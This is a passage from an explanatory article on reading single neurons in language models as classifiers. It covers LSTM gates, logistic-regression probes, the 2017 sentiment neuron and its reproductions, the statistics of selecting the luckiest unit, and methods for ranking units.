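# Single neurons as classifiers on transfer tasks: the sentiment neuron and its successors

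## Units, language models and probes

A neural language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. As it runs, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. A unit is one coordinate of that state, and its activation is its value at a given moment. Researchers have found single units whose activation correlates with a property of the text that nobody labelled during training, such as whether a quotation is open or, for the 2017 sentiment neuron, whether a review is favourable. Comparing such a unit's activation with a threshold turns the unit into a classifier. How much that classifier reveals about the network depends on the network's training task, how its units work and how the threshold was chosen.

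### Predicting the next byte

A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and the standard encoding of text spends one byte on each ordinary English letter, space or punctuation mark. A byte-level language model takes in one byte at a time and after each one puts out a probability for every candidate for the next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

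Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the bytes that came next, or equivalently to lower the average of −log P(next byte). Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that this is a form of classification, with the text so far as the input and the next symbol as the class. Nobody has to write labels, because the next symbol is already in the text.

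A recurrent network does the job with a state of fixed size. Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, write the general scheme in two lines:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

P(xₜ₊₁) = G(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the current byte and hₜ the state after it. The earlier text appears in neither line and can affect a prediction only through hₜ₋₁, so two openings that leave the network in the same state lead to the same predictions for any text that follows. Suppose a quotation opened two hundred bytes ago and hasn't closed. To predict the closing mark better than the base rate, the network must be in a different state from the one it would be in if no quotation had opened. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, call the hidden state an "online summary" of the sequence. This argument doesn't settle what form the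 summary takes, so the network could record the open quotation in one unit or as a faint pattern across thousands.

### Memory cells and gates

The recurrent networks in this line of work are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM keeps two vectors of equal length, the cell state c and the hidden state h. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give the update as

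cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g

hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where ⊙ means multiplying matching coordinates. The vectors f, i and o are the gates, and their entries lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell value survives. The input gate i sets how much new material enters the cell. That new material is g, with entries between −1 and 1. The output gate o controls how much of the cell shows in the hidden state, which is the part that the network's prediction draws on. All four vectors come from the same ingredients: the network multiplies the current input xₜ and the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁ by learned weights and squashes the result, with a sigmoid for the gates and a tanh for g.

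A cell can act as memory because its forget gate controls how much of its value carries over to the next byte. If a cell holds 0.8 and its input gate stays closed, a forget gate fixed at 1 keeps the value at 0.8 a hundred bytes later. At 0.99, the value falls to about 0.29 over the same span, and at 0.5 it drops below 0.001 within ten bytes. Karpathy and colleagues measured the gates of trained networks and found several cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 nearly all the time, and none that discarded its contents at every step.

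Units influence one another because every entry of hₜ₋₁ feeds into every gate through the weights, but the gates act on each unit separately. The seventh entry of f, for example, multiplies only the seventh entry of c, keeping or erasing the value stored there. Radford and colleagues suspected that this separation may favour storing a property in a single unit.

The 2017 network was a variant, the multiplicative LSTM of Krause and colleagues. It leaves the update of c as it was and changes what flows into the gates and into g. Wherever the ordinary LSTM uses hₜ₋₁, the variant uses an intermediate vector

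mₜ = (Wₘₓ xₜ) ⊙ (Wₘₕ hₜ₋₁)

in which Wₘₓ and Wₘₕ are learned matrices. Since xₜ is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the current byte, Wₘₓ xₜ simply picks out one column of Wₘₓ, a set of scaling factors belonging to that byte. The letter "q" therefore rescales the old state differently from a full stop, and in effect each possible byte has its own rule for passing from one state to the next. The price is 1.25 times as many recurrent weights for the same number of units.

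Krause and colleagues wanted their multiplicative network to recover faster from surprising characters, and they tested this on the Hutter Prize data, a benchmark of mostly English text and mark-up. On the most surprising characters, their network and a stacked LSTM had similar losses of 6.27 and 6.29 bits. One character later, the losses were 2.26 and 2.48 bits, a larger lead for the multiplicative network than its average over the whole test set.

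### Neurons in a transformer

Most later searches for single units have looked at transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it maintains a vector called the residual stream, the running sum of everything the layers so far have put out. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. Between them sit feed-forward layers, and the units inside these are what people usually mean by the "neurons" of a language model. In the set-up that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe, neuron j has the activation

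aⱼ = φ(wⱼ · γ(r) + bⱼ)

where r is the residual stream at the current token, γ rescales it, wⱼ and bⱼ are the neuron's learned weights and bias, and φ is a function (GeLU in their models) that stays close to zero for clearly negative inputs and passes large positive ones through almost unchanged. The layer then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by aⱼ, back into the stream.

The formula has no term for the neuron's own earlier value. An LSTM cell carries its content forward from byte to byte, whereas a feed-forward neuron computes a new activation at each token, and any information it reflects about earlier text reached r through attention. To classify a whole document such as a review, a researcher can therefore use an LSTM's final cell state as a summary. With a transformer neuron, the researcher has to choose a token or pool the activations over many tokens by taking their mean or maximum.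 Pooling loses detail. For example, Gurnee and colleagues note that an average over a French passage cannot separate a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs.

### Fitting a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts a label. The researcher runs labelled texts through the trained network, records the activations and fits the probe to them. The network's weights stay fixed.

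The usual probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each activation aⱼ by a weight wⱼ, adds everything up together with a constant b, and converts the total z into a probability:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probe outputs "positive" when p exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when z exceeds 0. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the method on a film review. They use six hand-chosen features, including the count of positive words (weight 2.5) and the count of negative words (weight −5.0), and calculate a 0.70 probability that the review is favourable. A probe does the same arithmetic with activations in place of these features. With only one unit, fitting w and b amounts to choosing a threshold for its activation a. If w is positive, z exceeds 0 whenever a is greater than −b/w.

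With thousands of units and few labelled texts, a probe can fit its training data by accident, and a penalty on the weights restrains it. Instead of the classification loss alone, the fitting procedure minimises one of these:

L1: loss + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

L2: loss + λ · (w₁² + w₂² + …)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The L1 penalty pushes a weight toward zero with the same force however small the weight is, so a unit that contributes too little to the prediction ends up with a weight of exactly zero. The L2 penalty's force fades as the weight shrinks, which leaves many small weights and few zeros. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2022) describes the L1 result as "spiky", with a few specialised neurons dominating, and says that L2 brings out groups of neurons instead.

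An L1 probe can give zero weight to a unit that carries the relevant information, because the probe can do without that unit when another carries the same information. If two units have identical activations, splitting a weight of 1 evenly between them halves the L2 penalty, from 1 to 0.5, so an L2 probe divides the weight evenly. The L1 penalty is 1 either way, so an L1 probe may put all the weight on one unit and none on the other.

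Researchers can also limit the number of units directly. Gurnee and colleagues do this with k-sparse probes, which are linear probes with at most k non-zero weights. A probe with k = 1 is the single-unit classifier, which compares one unit's value with a threshold.

### A toy example

Suppose a network has two units, A and B, with the following invented final activations on six short reviews. The first four reviews are for fitting, and the last two are for testing.

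| Review | Label | Unit A | Unit B | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Loved it." | positive | 0.5 | 0.2 | fitting |
| "Great cast, great songs, great fun." | positive | 0.7 | 0.6 | fitting |
| "Dull." | negative | −0.5 | 0.1 | fitting |
| "A complete waste of money." | negative | −0.7 | 0.5 | fitting |
| "Not bad at all." | positive | −0.1 | 0.3 | test |
| "Great idea, awful film." | negative | −0.3 | 0.4 | test |

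Unit B mostly follows review length, and no threshold on it correctly classifies more than three of the four reviews used for fitting. Unit A separates all four, and the natural threshold is 0, halfway between the groups. An L1 probe also uses only A, giving B a weight of exactly zero at any penalty strength where A's weight is nonzero. An L2 probe would give B a small positive weight.

The classifier's accuracy falls from 100% on the fitting reviews to 50% on the two test reviews. It correctly calls "Great idea, awful film." negative, since −0.3 is below 0, but it wrongly calls "Not bad at all." negative too. Lowering the threshold to −0.2 would sort all six reviews correctly, but the test reviews would then have helped set the threshold, leaving no reviews to test it on.

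The choice of unit needs the same safeguards as the choice of threshold. A unit whose values are unrelated to sentiment still has a one-in-three chance of separating two positive reviews from two negative ones, with either pair scoring higher. If all 4,096 units in the 2017 network were unrelated to sentiment, about 1,365 would pass this four-review check. Larger labelled sets make such chance separations rare, and held-out testing (scoring on texts not used to choose the weights, the unit or the threshold) exposes most of those that remain.

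### The quotation and line-position cells

The immediate precursor of the sentiment neuron was a set of 2015 experiments by Karpathy and colleagues. They trained character-level LSTMs on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and on the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). They then printed passages with each character coloured by tanh(c) for one chosen cell, from red at −1 to blue at +1.

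One cell turned on inside quotation marks and off outside them. Another tracked the position in a line, starting at a high value and falling a little with each character until the next newline. In the kernel code, some cells responded to comments or to the condition of an "if" statement, and the activation of one cell increased with the depth of indentation. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, even though training carried error signals back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues guessed that such cells first form on shorter patterns and then extend to longer ones.

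Both cells store information that helps predict the next character. Lines in the *War and Peace* file break roughly every 70 characters, and a model that uses only the last 20 characters cannot determine its position in the line. The LSTM predicted line breaks better than a 20-character statistical model did.

A network can also represent the same count in several dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transformer from Anthropic. Linear regression on the residual stream predicted the number of characters since the last newline with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Yet when they averaged the stream separately for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A transformer is a different kind of network, so this doesn't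 contradict the 2015 counter cell result. It does mean that a good linear read-out of a quantity is weak evidence that the network stores that quantity along a single line, let alone in a single unit.

Karpathy and colleagues found their cells by eye. Sajjad and colleagues class this as visualisation and object that it is subjective and that nobody can inspect every unit of a large network this way. Visual inspection also doesn't measure how often the quotation cell is on when no quotation is open, or show whether another cell tracks quotations equally well. A short script could have labelled nearly every character of the novel as inside or outside quotation marks, making it possible to measure the accuracy of a threshold on the quotation cell and on every other cell in the network.

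## The sentiment neuron experiment of 2017

Radford and colleagues came across the sentiment neuron while trying to learn useful representations of text without labels. A well-known method at the time, skip-thought vectors, trained an encoder on books to predict the sentences before and after a given one. On many classification tasks it did worse than models trained directly on labels, even when only a few thousand labels were available. Radford and colleagues suspected that this was because novels have little in common with the consumer reviews used in some of these tasks, and because the models of the day may have been too small to keep the details that matter. So they chose sentiment as their task and trained a large model on a very large corpus of similar text, which they picked to get a good representation of sentiment.

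### Training on Amazon reviews

The corpus held more than 82 million product reviews from May 1996 to July 2014, totaling over 38 billion bytes. Radford and colleagues split it into 1,000 equal shards and held out one for validation and one for testing. The network was a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units and roughly 82 million weights. In earlier tests on smaller networks, the multiplicative version had learned faster than an ordinary LSTM.

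The model made one pass over the data, in a million weight updates, each on a batch of 128 sequences of 256 bytes. Its state at the end of one sequence became its starting state for the next, so it could retain information for longer than 256 bytes even though the error signal was propagated back no further than that. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the blog post published alongside the paper, gives the training speed as 12,500 characters per second. At that rate, one pass took about a month on four graphics processors.

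The trained network's average loss was 1.12 bits per byte, the same as if it had given the correct next byte a probability of 0.46 every time. A model that gave all 256 possible bytes equal probability would have a loss of 8 bits per byte.

### From 4,096 units to one

Radford and colleagues turned a text into features by running the network over its bytes, starting with the network's state set to zero. Before doing this, they replaced the text's newlines with spaces, because newlines had separated reviews during training and might have caused the network to reset its state. They then added a newline and a space before the text and a space after it. The features were the 4,096 entries of the final cell state c, each passed through tanh to bring it between −1 and 1.

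The probe therefore uses the memory cells directly, rather than the hidden state h from which the network makes its predictions. The tanh affects a probe that combines many units, but not a single-unit classifier. Because tanh is strictly increasing, a threshold on c and the matching threshold on tanh(c) divide the reviews in the same way.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression to these features. For the classification tasks they used an L1 penalty instead of the L2 penalty used in earlier work of this kind, because L1 did better when labels were very scarce. Their main benchmark was the binary version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which has 6,920 labelled training sentences from film reviews. The regression reached 91.8% accuracy, against 90.2% for the best earlier system, an ensemble of 30 models. According to OpenAI, 11 labelled sentences were enough to match a convolutional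 network trained on all 6,920, and 232 were enough to match the ensemble.

Radford and colleagues took the success of the L1 penalty as a sign that many of the units were irrelevant, because L1 is known to reduce the number of labels a probe needs in that case. According to OpenAI's post, the fitted probe used "surprisingly few" of the units. The researchers then compared how much each unit contributed to the probes on various datasets, and one unit stood out.

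A threshold on the sentiment neuron alone correctly classified 92.30% of the test reviews in IMDB, a dataset of full-length film reviews, while a probe on all 4,096 units of the model's state classified 92.88%. The single neuron did slightly better than a strong supervised classifier built on sequences of up to three words (91.87%), but a method trained on both labelled and unlabelled reviews did better still, at 94.09%.

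A histogram of the unit's final values on IMDB has two peaks, one made up mostly of negative reviews and the other mostly of positive ones. This helps explain why so few labels sufficed. When few reviews fall between the peaks, a slightly misplaced threshold reduces accuracy only slightly.

Radford and colleagues also coloured the text of six reviews by the unit's value after each character, and described the unit as an online estimate of the review's "local sentiment". OpenAI notes large shifts at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and at the ends of sentences. In a sentence saying that most of something "got lost in the film", the value dropped after "lost" and dropped further when the sentence ended, although "in the film" carries no sentiment of its own. A unit that reacted only to emotive words wouldn't show this second drop. The six reviews were drawn at random from 100 chosen for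 high contrast, so they show the unit at its clearest and provide little evidence of how it behaves on lukewarm reviews.

### Results on other tasks

The 2017 paper reports only one test accuracy for the unit by itself, 92.30% on IMDB. Its other scores all come from probes on the full state and vary a good deal with the task.

| Dataset | What the probe predicts | All 4,096 units | Best competing result in the paper |
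|---|---|---|---|
| CR | sentiment of sentences from product reviews | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| MR | sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| SST, two classes | sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| SST, fine-grained | degree of sentiment in the same kind of sentence | 52.9% | 53.6% |
| IMDB | sentiment of whole film reviews | 92.88% | 94.09% |
| Yelp | sentiment of whole reviews of businesses | 95.22% | 95.64% |
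| SUBJ | whether a sentence is subjective or objective | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| MPQA | polarity of an opinion | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Microsoft Paraphrase Corpus | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| SICK | how related two sentences are (correlation) | 0.792 | 0.868 |

The network led only on short pieces of review text with a two-way sentiment label. Its biggest lead was on CR, whose sentences come from Amazon reviews. Radford and colleagues say this dataset almost certainly overlaps with their training corpus, so the network may have been trained on some of those sentences. On subjectivity and opinion polarity it had no clear advantage over other unsupervised methods. On SICK, where people rate how related two sentences are in meaning, even skip-thought vectors did better (0.858). SICK draws on descriptions of images and videos, including one of a sea turtle hunting for fish.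 Training only on product reviews would have done little to make the network represent such content precisely.

The Yelp results show a different limit. The dataset has 598,000 reviews, about ten times as many examples as any other in the paper, yet accuracy levelled off after around ten labelled examples. Using ten thousand times as many labels added little more than one percentage point. A linear classifier on the 500,000 most frequent word sequences ended up slightly more accurate. Radford and colleagues call this a "capacity ceiling" and offer several explanations. Reviews of businesses focus on hospitality, location and atmosphere, which product reviews rarely mention. A byte-level model may also put too much weight on the last few sentences of a long document. And a linear probe on a frozen network eventually stops improving with more labels, while a model trained end to end can continue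 to improve.

The plateau is consistent with a dominant sentiment unit, but the Yelp curve comes from a probe on the full state, and a handful of good units would produce much the same shape. If one unit carries most of the sentiment information, ten labels are enough to set the threshold, and more labels can only help the probe use weaker signals in the other units.

### Generating reviews with the unit clamped

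A language model can also generate text by drawing a byte from its predicted distribution, taking that byte as its next input, and repeating. Radford and colleagues generated reviews this way while they clamped the sentiment unit, holding its hidden-state value at 1 or −1, the limits of its range, at every step.

The evidence is a table of ten samples, five for each setting, which the caption describes as random. With the unit at 1, the network produced text such as "Best hammock ever!" and a review of trousers that ends with a recommendation. With the unit at −1, it wrote about a package that arrived blank and called it "A waste of time and money." The negative samples are more mixed, and three of the five open with praise, such as "Great little item", before turning to complaints. Radford and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that it may reflect the training corpus, which has more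 than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

The same imbalance affects how much evidence each half of the table provides. If the unclamped network wrote five positive reviews for every negative one, five positive samples in a row would turn up 40% of the time without a clamp, since (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.40. Five negative ones would turn up about once in 7,800 attempts. Nearly all the evidence that the clamp had an effect is therefore in the negative column, even though the results there are mixed. Radford and colleagues don't report how often the generated text had the intended sentiment, and the table has no comparison samples generated without a clamp or with a different unit clamped. The table shows convincingly that the unit can push the output towards complaint, but not how reliably it does so or what happens to the rest of the text when it does.

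### Reproductions

A single trained network might have developed such a unit by luck. In a later version of the paper, submitted to the ICLR machine-learning conference for 2018, Radford and colleagues address this possibility by training a second network with the same settings except for how its weights were parameterised. Its best single unit, chosen on validation data, scored 92.42% on the IMDB test set, slightly more than the original. They conclude that the sentiment unit is a "convergent representation", meaning that separate training runs arrive at it independently.

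Puri, Kirby and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA then trained a multiplicative LSTM of the same size on the same reviews, as described in *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018). They cut the training time from a month to about four hours by spreading the work over 128 processors. This run made three passes over the data and reached 1.132 bits per character, and a classifier using all the units scored 90.1% on SST and 90.4% on IMDB. Slower runs came closer to the original figures, and a network with 8,192 units reached 1.038 bits per character and 93.8% on SST.

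When Puri and colleagues set the learning rate badly, the network predicted text less well and a probe on its state classified sentiment less accurately. One such run ended at 1.476 bits per character and reached only 65.4% accuracy on SST. Across all runs, networks that predicted reviews better also tended to allow more accurate sentiment classification, though the two measures were not closely related among the good runs. The paper doesn't report accuracy for a single unit, but the code NVIDIA released includes a search for one. It fits a logistic regression on all units, ranks them, and fits a second regression on the top few, by default just one.

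Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retrained the model at Kira Systems. When they plotted the weights of a probe fitted to SST, one unit's weight was again far larger in magnitude than the rest, but the unit had the opposite sign, with its value falling for favourable reviews and rising for unfavourable ones. They report that the sentiment unit in NVIDIA's network was also reversed.

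The reversal is harmless because of a symmetry in the LSTM's equations. If we negate all the weights that produce a unit's new material gⱼ, then gⱼ changes sign, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), and so do the cell value cⱼ and the hidden value hⱼ. If we also negate all the weights applied to hⱼ, the two changes cancel, so every gate and prediction stays the same and only the sign of unit j's values differs. If the random starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, training is equally likely to end in either version. The unit's position in the list of 4,096 is arbitrary for a similar reason. A reproduction can therefore be expected to yield a unit that tracks sentiment, but not one with a particular position or sign.

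Donnelly and Roegiest also tested the original network, using the weights that OpenAI had released and their own split of the data. On IMDB, they got 91.46% accuracy from the sentiment neuron alone and 92.28% from all units. Both figures are a little lower than in the 2017 paper and the gap between them is a little wider, but the single neuron still does almost as well as all units together.

The amount of training text seems to matter. In *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Freiburg, Denk (2018) trained smaller LSTMs on 0.2 million, 2 million and 20 million Amazon reviews. No sentiment unit emerged with 0.2 million reviews, but a network of 2,048 units trained on 20 million had one. Probes on all units reached about 87% on SST, compared with 92% for the original model. Denk found that accuracy improved with more data and more units,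 while the length of the training sequences hardly mattered.

The unit therefore isn't a fluke of one training run. But all these networks were LSTMs trained on Amazon reviews, so their agreement doesn't show how much the reviews and the architecture each contributed.

### What the researchers concluded

Radford and colleagues write that the small gap on IMDB, 0.58 percentage points, suggests that "almost all information the model retains that is relevant to sentiment analysis" is in "a single scalar", meaning one number. Their claim covers only the information that the network retained, which may be less than the review contained. In its post, OpenAI drops the qualifier "suggests" and says that the neuron "contains almost all of the sentiment signal".

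Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the network recovered sentiment in such a "precise, disentangled, interpretable, and manipulable way". They suggest that sentiment may simply be very useful for predicting reviews. Suppose a reviewer is about to write either "love" or "hate", and the earlier text lets the network give the correct first letter a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Its loss on that byte falls by log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, which is a large reduction for a network whose average loss is 1.12 bits per byte. Similar choices recur throughout a review. This would explain why the network learned to track sentiment, but not why it did so in one unit. For that, they offer only a tentative guess about the LSTM's gates.

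"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" stresses that what a network learns depends heavily on its training text, and calls it unrealistic to expect a network trained on product reviews to represent the precise meaning of an image caption. OpenAI's post goes further and states the belief that the phenomenon is "a general property of certain large neural networks" that learn to predict the next step of their input. A few paragraphs later, it admits that the underlying phenomena "remain more mysterious than clear".

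### From accuracy to function

A name like "sentiment neuron" carries a claim about function, namely that representing sentiment is what this unit does in the network. Accuracy alone doesn't establish that. An argument that starts from the 92.30% and ends with a claim about function needs at least these five premises:

1. The accuracy is no artefact of selection. The unit didn't just happen to be the luckiest of 4,096 candidates on the data used to score it.
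2. The accuracy carries to other data, beyond the texts used to choose the unit and set its threshold.
3. The information is not equally available elsewhere in the network's state.
4. The network uses the unit, so that its predictions depend on the unit's value.
5. The unit responds to sentiment and to little else.

The 2017 work's strongest evidence concerns selection. Radford and colleagues picked the unit in their second network on validation data, and it still scored 92.42% on the test set. The evidence for transfer to other data is weaker. The unit did transfer from Amazon product reviews to IMDB film reviews, but both are English reviews. The scores on Yelp, SUBJ and SICK don't show that the unit transfers further, because they came from classifiers that used the network's full state.

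The gap between 92.30% and 92.88% measures how much the other 4,095 units add to a probe that already has the sentiment neuron. Even an exact copy of that neuron would add nothing, so the small gap isn't evidence that the other units contain little sentiment information, though the "single scalar" inference depends on reading it that way. Finding out what the other units contain requires fitting a probe without the sentiment neuron, and when Donnelly and Roegiest did so, accuracy hardly fell.

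No probe, however accurate, can show whether the network uses the unit. If all the weights leading out of the unit were zero, a probe could still read sentiment from it, but the unit's value would not affect any prediction. In the 2017 paper, only the clamped samples provide direct evidence on whether the network uses the unit.

There is even less evidence on what else the unit responds to. IMDB reviews are divided into two classes, which a unit could separate by tracking something correlated with sentiment, such as whether the reviewer recommends buying the product. It could also track sentiment in reviews but respond to something unrelated in recipes or news reports. High accuracy on IMDB is compatible with both possibilities. It is also an imperfect test of whether the unit estimates local sentiment, because the IMDB label reflects the reviewer's overall verdict, and a review can end with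 a negative remark about a film the reviewer loved.

These premises can fail independently, so a single number can't show whether they all hold. A unit might pass every test on held-out data but share its information with a hundred others, or it might drive the network's output while responding to several unrelated things.

Even if all five premises are true of the sentiment neuron, they show only that a network can devote a unit to a concept. They don't support the further inference, often drawn from the sentiment neuron, that neural networks in general store concepts on individual units. Finding out how often networks do so would require studying many concepts in many networks, and sentiment in a network trained on reviews is about as favourable a case as anyone could choose. The 2017 results also give a reason for caution. A probe on the full state told subjective sentences from objective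 ones with 94.6% accuracy, a higher figure than for sentiment on SST, but Radford and colleagues report no subjectivity neuron.

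## What the accuracy of a single unit measures

Building a single-unit classifier takes three choices: a unit j, a threshold t, and a direction s, which is +1 if high values count as positive and −1 if low values do. The classifier labels a text positive when

s · (aⱼ − t) > 0

where aⱼ is the unit's activation on that text. Single-unit accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly. The figure depends on the test texts as well as on the unit, and on how the researcher made the three choices.

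### Accuracy and separation

Suppose a unit's activation follows a normal distribution in each class, with mean μ₊ on positive texts, mean μ₋ on negative texts and the same standard deviation σ in both. The separation of the classes is

d′ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ

If the two classes are equally large, the threshold with the fewest errors lies halfway between the means, d′/2 standard deviations from each. A positive text ends up on the wrong side when its activation is more than d′/2 standard deviations below the positive mean. The probability of that is Φ(−d′/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. By symmetry, negative texts have the same error rate, so

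accuracy = 1 − Φ(−d′/2) = Φ(d′/2)

By the same formula, the sentiment neuron's 92.3% accuracy on IMDB corresponds to d′ ≈ 2.85, and an accuracy of 55% corresponds to d′ ≈ 0.25. An equal mixture of two such curves has two peaks only if d′ is greater than 2. For a unit with 55% accuracy, the two curves almost coincide, and a histogram of its values would have a single peak. The two-peaked histogram that Radford and colleagues published for the sentiment neuron is about what a d′ of 2.85 should produce.

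Real activations may not be normally distributed, in which case the conversion is only approximate. For example, if a unit's only values are 1 and −1, and its sign is right for 92.3% of the texts in each class, its class means are ±0.846 and its standard deviation within each class is 0.533, so d′ is 3.17. The formula then gives an accuracy of 94.4%, which is two points too high.

### How well the luckiest unit does

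Suppose that none of a network's 4,096 units is related to the label. On 100 texts, half of them positive, a unit that splits the texts about evenly gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. For n texts, the standard deviation of the accuracy is 50%/√n.

The best of 4,096 coins does much better than a typical one. Let p be the probability that a unit's accuracy differs from 50% by at least z standard deviations. Differences in both directions count, because a unit that is wrong 69% of the time becomes right 69% of the time when the researcher reverses its direction. If the units are independent, the probability that none of them gets that far is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁹⁶. Setting this to one half gives the typical record:

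(1 − p)⁴⁰⁹⁶ = 1/2, so p ≈ 0.00017 and z ≈ 3.76

best accuracy by luck ≈ 50% + 3.76 · 50%/√n

With 100 texts this comes to about 69% (50% + 18.8%). With 25,000 texts it is 51.2%. The table also gives this figure for 524,288 units, the number of feed-forward neurons in the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues searched.

| Balanced texts | Best of 4,096 unrelated units | Best of 524,288 unrelated units |
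|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 58% |
| 25,000 | 51.2% | 51.5% |

Making the network 128 times as large has far less effect than using more texts. Fitting the threshold on the same texts slightly increases the accuracy due to luck, raising the first column to about 71% for 100 texts and 51.4% for 25,000. These figures tend to be too high because units in a real network are often correlated, which leaves fewer independent chances.

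The IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews. Even if Radford and colleagues had picked the unit, its direction and its threshold on those reviews, chance alone would have produced an accuracy of only about 51%. The unit's accuracy was 92.30%, more than 130 standard deviations above 50%, so selection can't explain it, and the first premise holds for the sentiment neuron. But suppose a researcher searches a large network and scores its units on the same 100 texts, then claims that one of them detects a property with 65% accuracy. Selection can easily explain that result, because a search through pure noise would usually find a unit that scores higher.

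### Separate texts for choosing and scoring

A unit that reached 69% by luck can be detected by held-out scoring, because its accuracy falls back to about 50% on new texts. With few texts, however, the search may also miss a better unit. Suppose one unit in the network has a true accuracy of 60%. On 100 texts it has only about a 4% chance of reaching 69%, so an unrelated unit will usually beat it. Held-out scoring would then show that the chosen unit is uninformative, but it would not reveal the informative one.

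*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) extends the rule of separate data to verbal descriptions of units. A description should be tested on data disjoint from the data that suggested it. The rule is easy to break slightly. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues compared ways of choosing units, they reported the held-out score of the best layer for each property, which means they selected the layer on the test data. This probably matters little, because their models have at most 32 layers and the random units in the comparison had the same advantage.

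A held-out score still has sampling error. For a unit with a true accuracy of 92.3%, the 95% margin of error is about ±5 percentage points with 100 test texts and ±0.3 with 25,000.

### Ways of choosing the unit

The quickest method scores each unit by its mean activation on positive texts minus its mean on negative ones, then selects the unit with the largest absolute difference. This ignores the spread of the activations. Suppose one unit has class means of 0 and 10 and a standard deviation of 10, while another has means of 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The first has the larger difference, but its d′ is 1 and its accuracy is 69%, while the second has a d′ of 4 and an accuracy of 98%. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation accounts for the spread. The F-statistic, which Gurnee and colleagues also tried, does this in effect, because for two equal classes it ranks units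 in the same order as the size of d′.

Mutual information measures how many bits a unit's activation provides about the label, up to 1 bit for two equally common classes. It can detect patterns that a difference of means misses. If a unit is near zero on positive texts and far from zero, in either direction, on negative ones, its class means may be identical even though its value reveals the label. A single threshold can't fully separate the classes in this case, so the most informative unit isn't always the best single-unit classifier.

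A third method fits a probe to all units with an L1 penalty and selects the unit with the largest absolute weight. Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron in roughly this way. But a unit's weight reflects what it adds to the other units in the probe, which may differ from how well it classifies alone. The choice can also be unstable when several units carry the same information.

Exact sparse optimisation searches directly for the k units that give the lowest classification loss. For k = 1 this is simple, since a computer can fit a threshold to each of the 4,096 units. But there are about 8.4 million pairs and 11 billion triples, so Gurnee and colleagues needed a specialised algorithm that rules out most combinations without trying them.

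They compared the methods on more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, a family of transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their measure was F1, which combines precision, the share of the classifier's positive calls that are right, with recall, the share of true positives that it finds:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Way of choosing units | F1, one unit | F1, eight units | Running time (seconds) |
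|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Logistic-regression weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Exact sparse optimisation | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The methods perform almost equally well when selecting a single unit, though ranking by weights is slightly worse than the rest. With eight units, ranking by weights does best, probably because a probe fitted to all units favours ones that complement each other, whereas the difference of means can select eight units that carry nearly the same signal.

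Some of the agreement comes from the set-up. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first cut each layer down to the 1,024 units with the largest difference of means, and to the top 50 for the exact search. This might have removed units that only mutual information could detect before the methods were compared. The exact search also had a 60-second limit, which it often reached for larger k, so those results aren't guaranteed to be optimal.

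### A good ranking and a good classifier

Most studies of small sets of units rank the units with a probe, then train the same kind of probe on the top k and treat its accuracy as evidence that the ranking is good. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that this accuracy depends on the quality of the classifier as well as the ranking, since a powerful classifier can do well with badly chosen units and a weak one can do badly even with the best units available.

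They tested this on multilingual BERT, a transformer trained on many languages, which represents each word by 768 numbers per layer. The tasks were to predict grammatical attributes such as number, gender and tense in nine languages from three different layers, 156 settings in all. They used three rankings:

- *Linear* fits a linear probe to all units and ranks them by absolute weight.
- *Gaussian* models the units' values in each class as normally distributed and adds units one at a time, always taking the one that most improves the classifier.
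- *Probeless* trains no classifier and ranks units by the differences between their class means.

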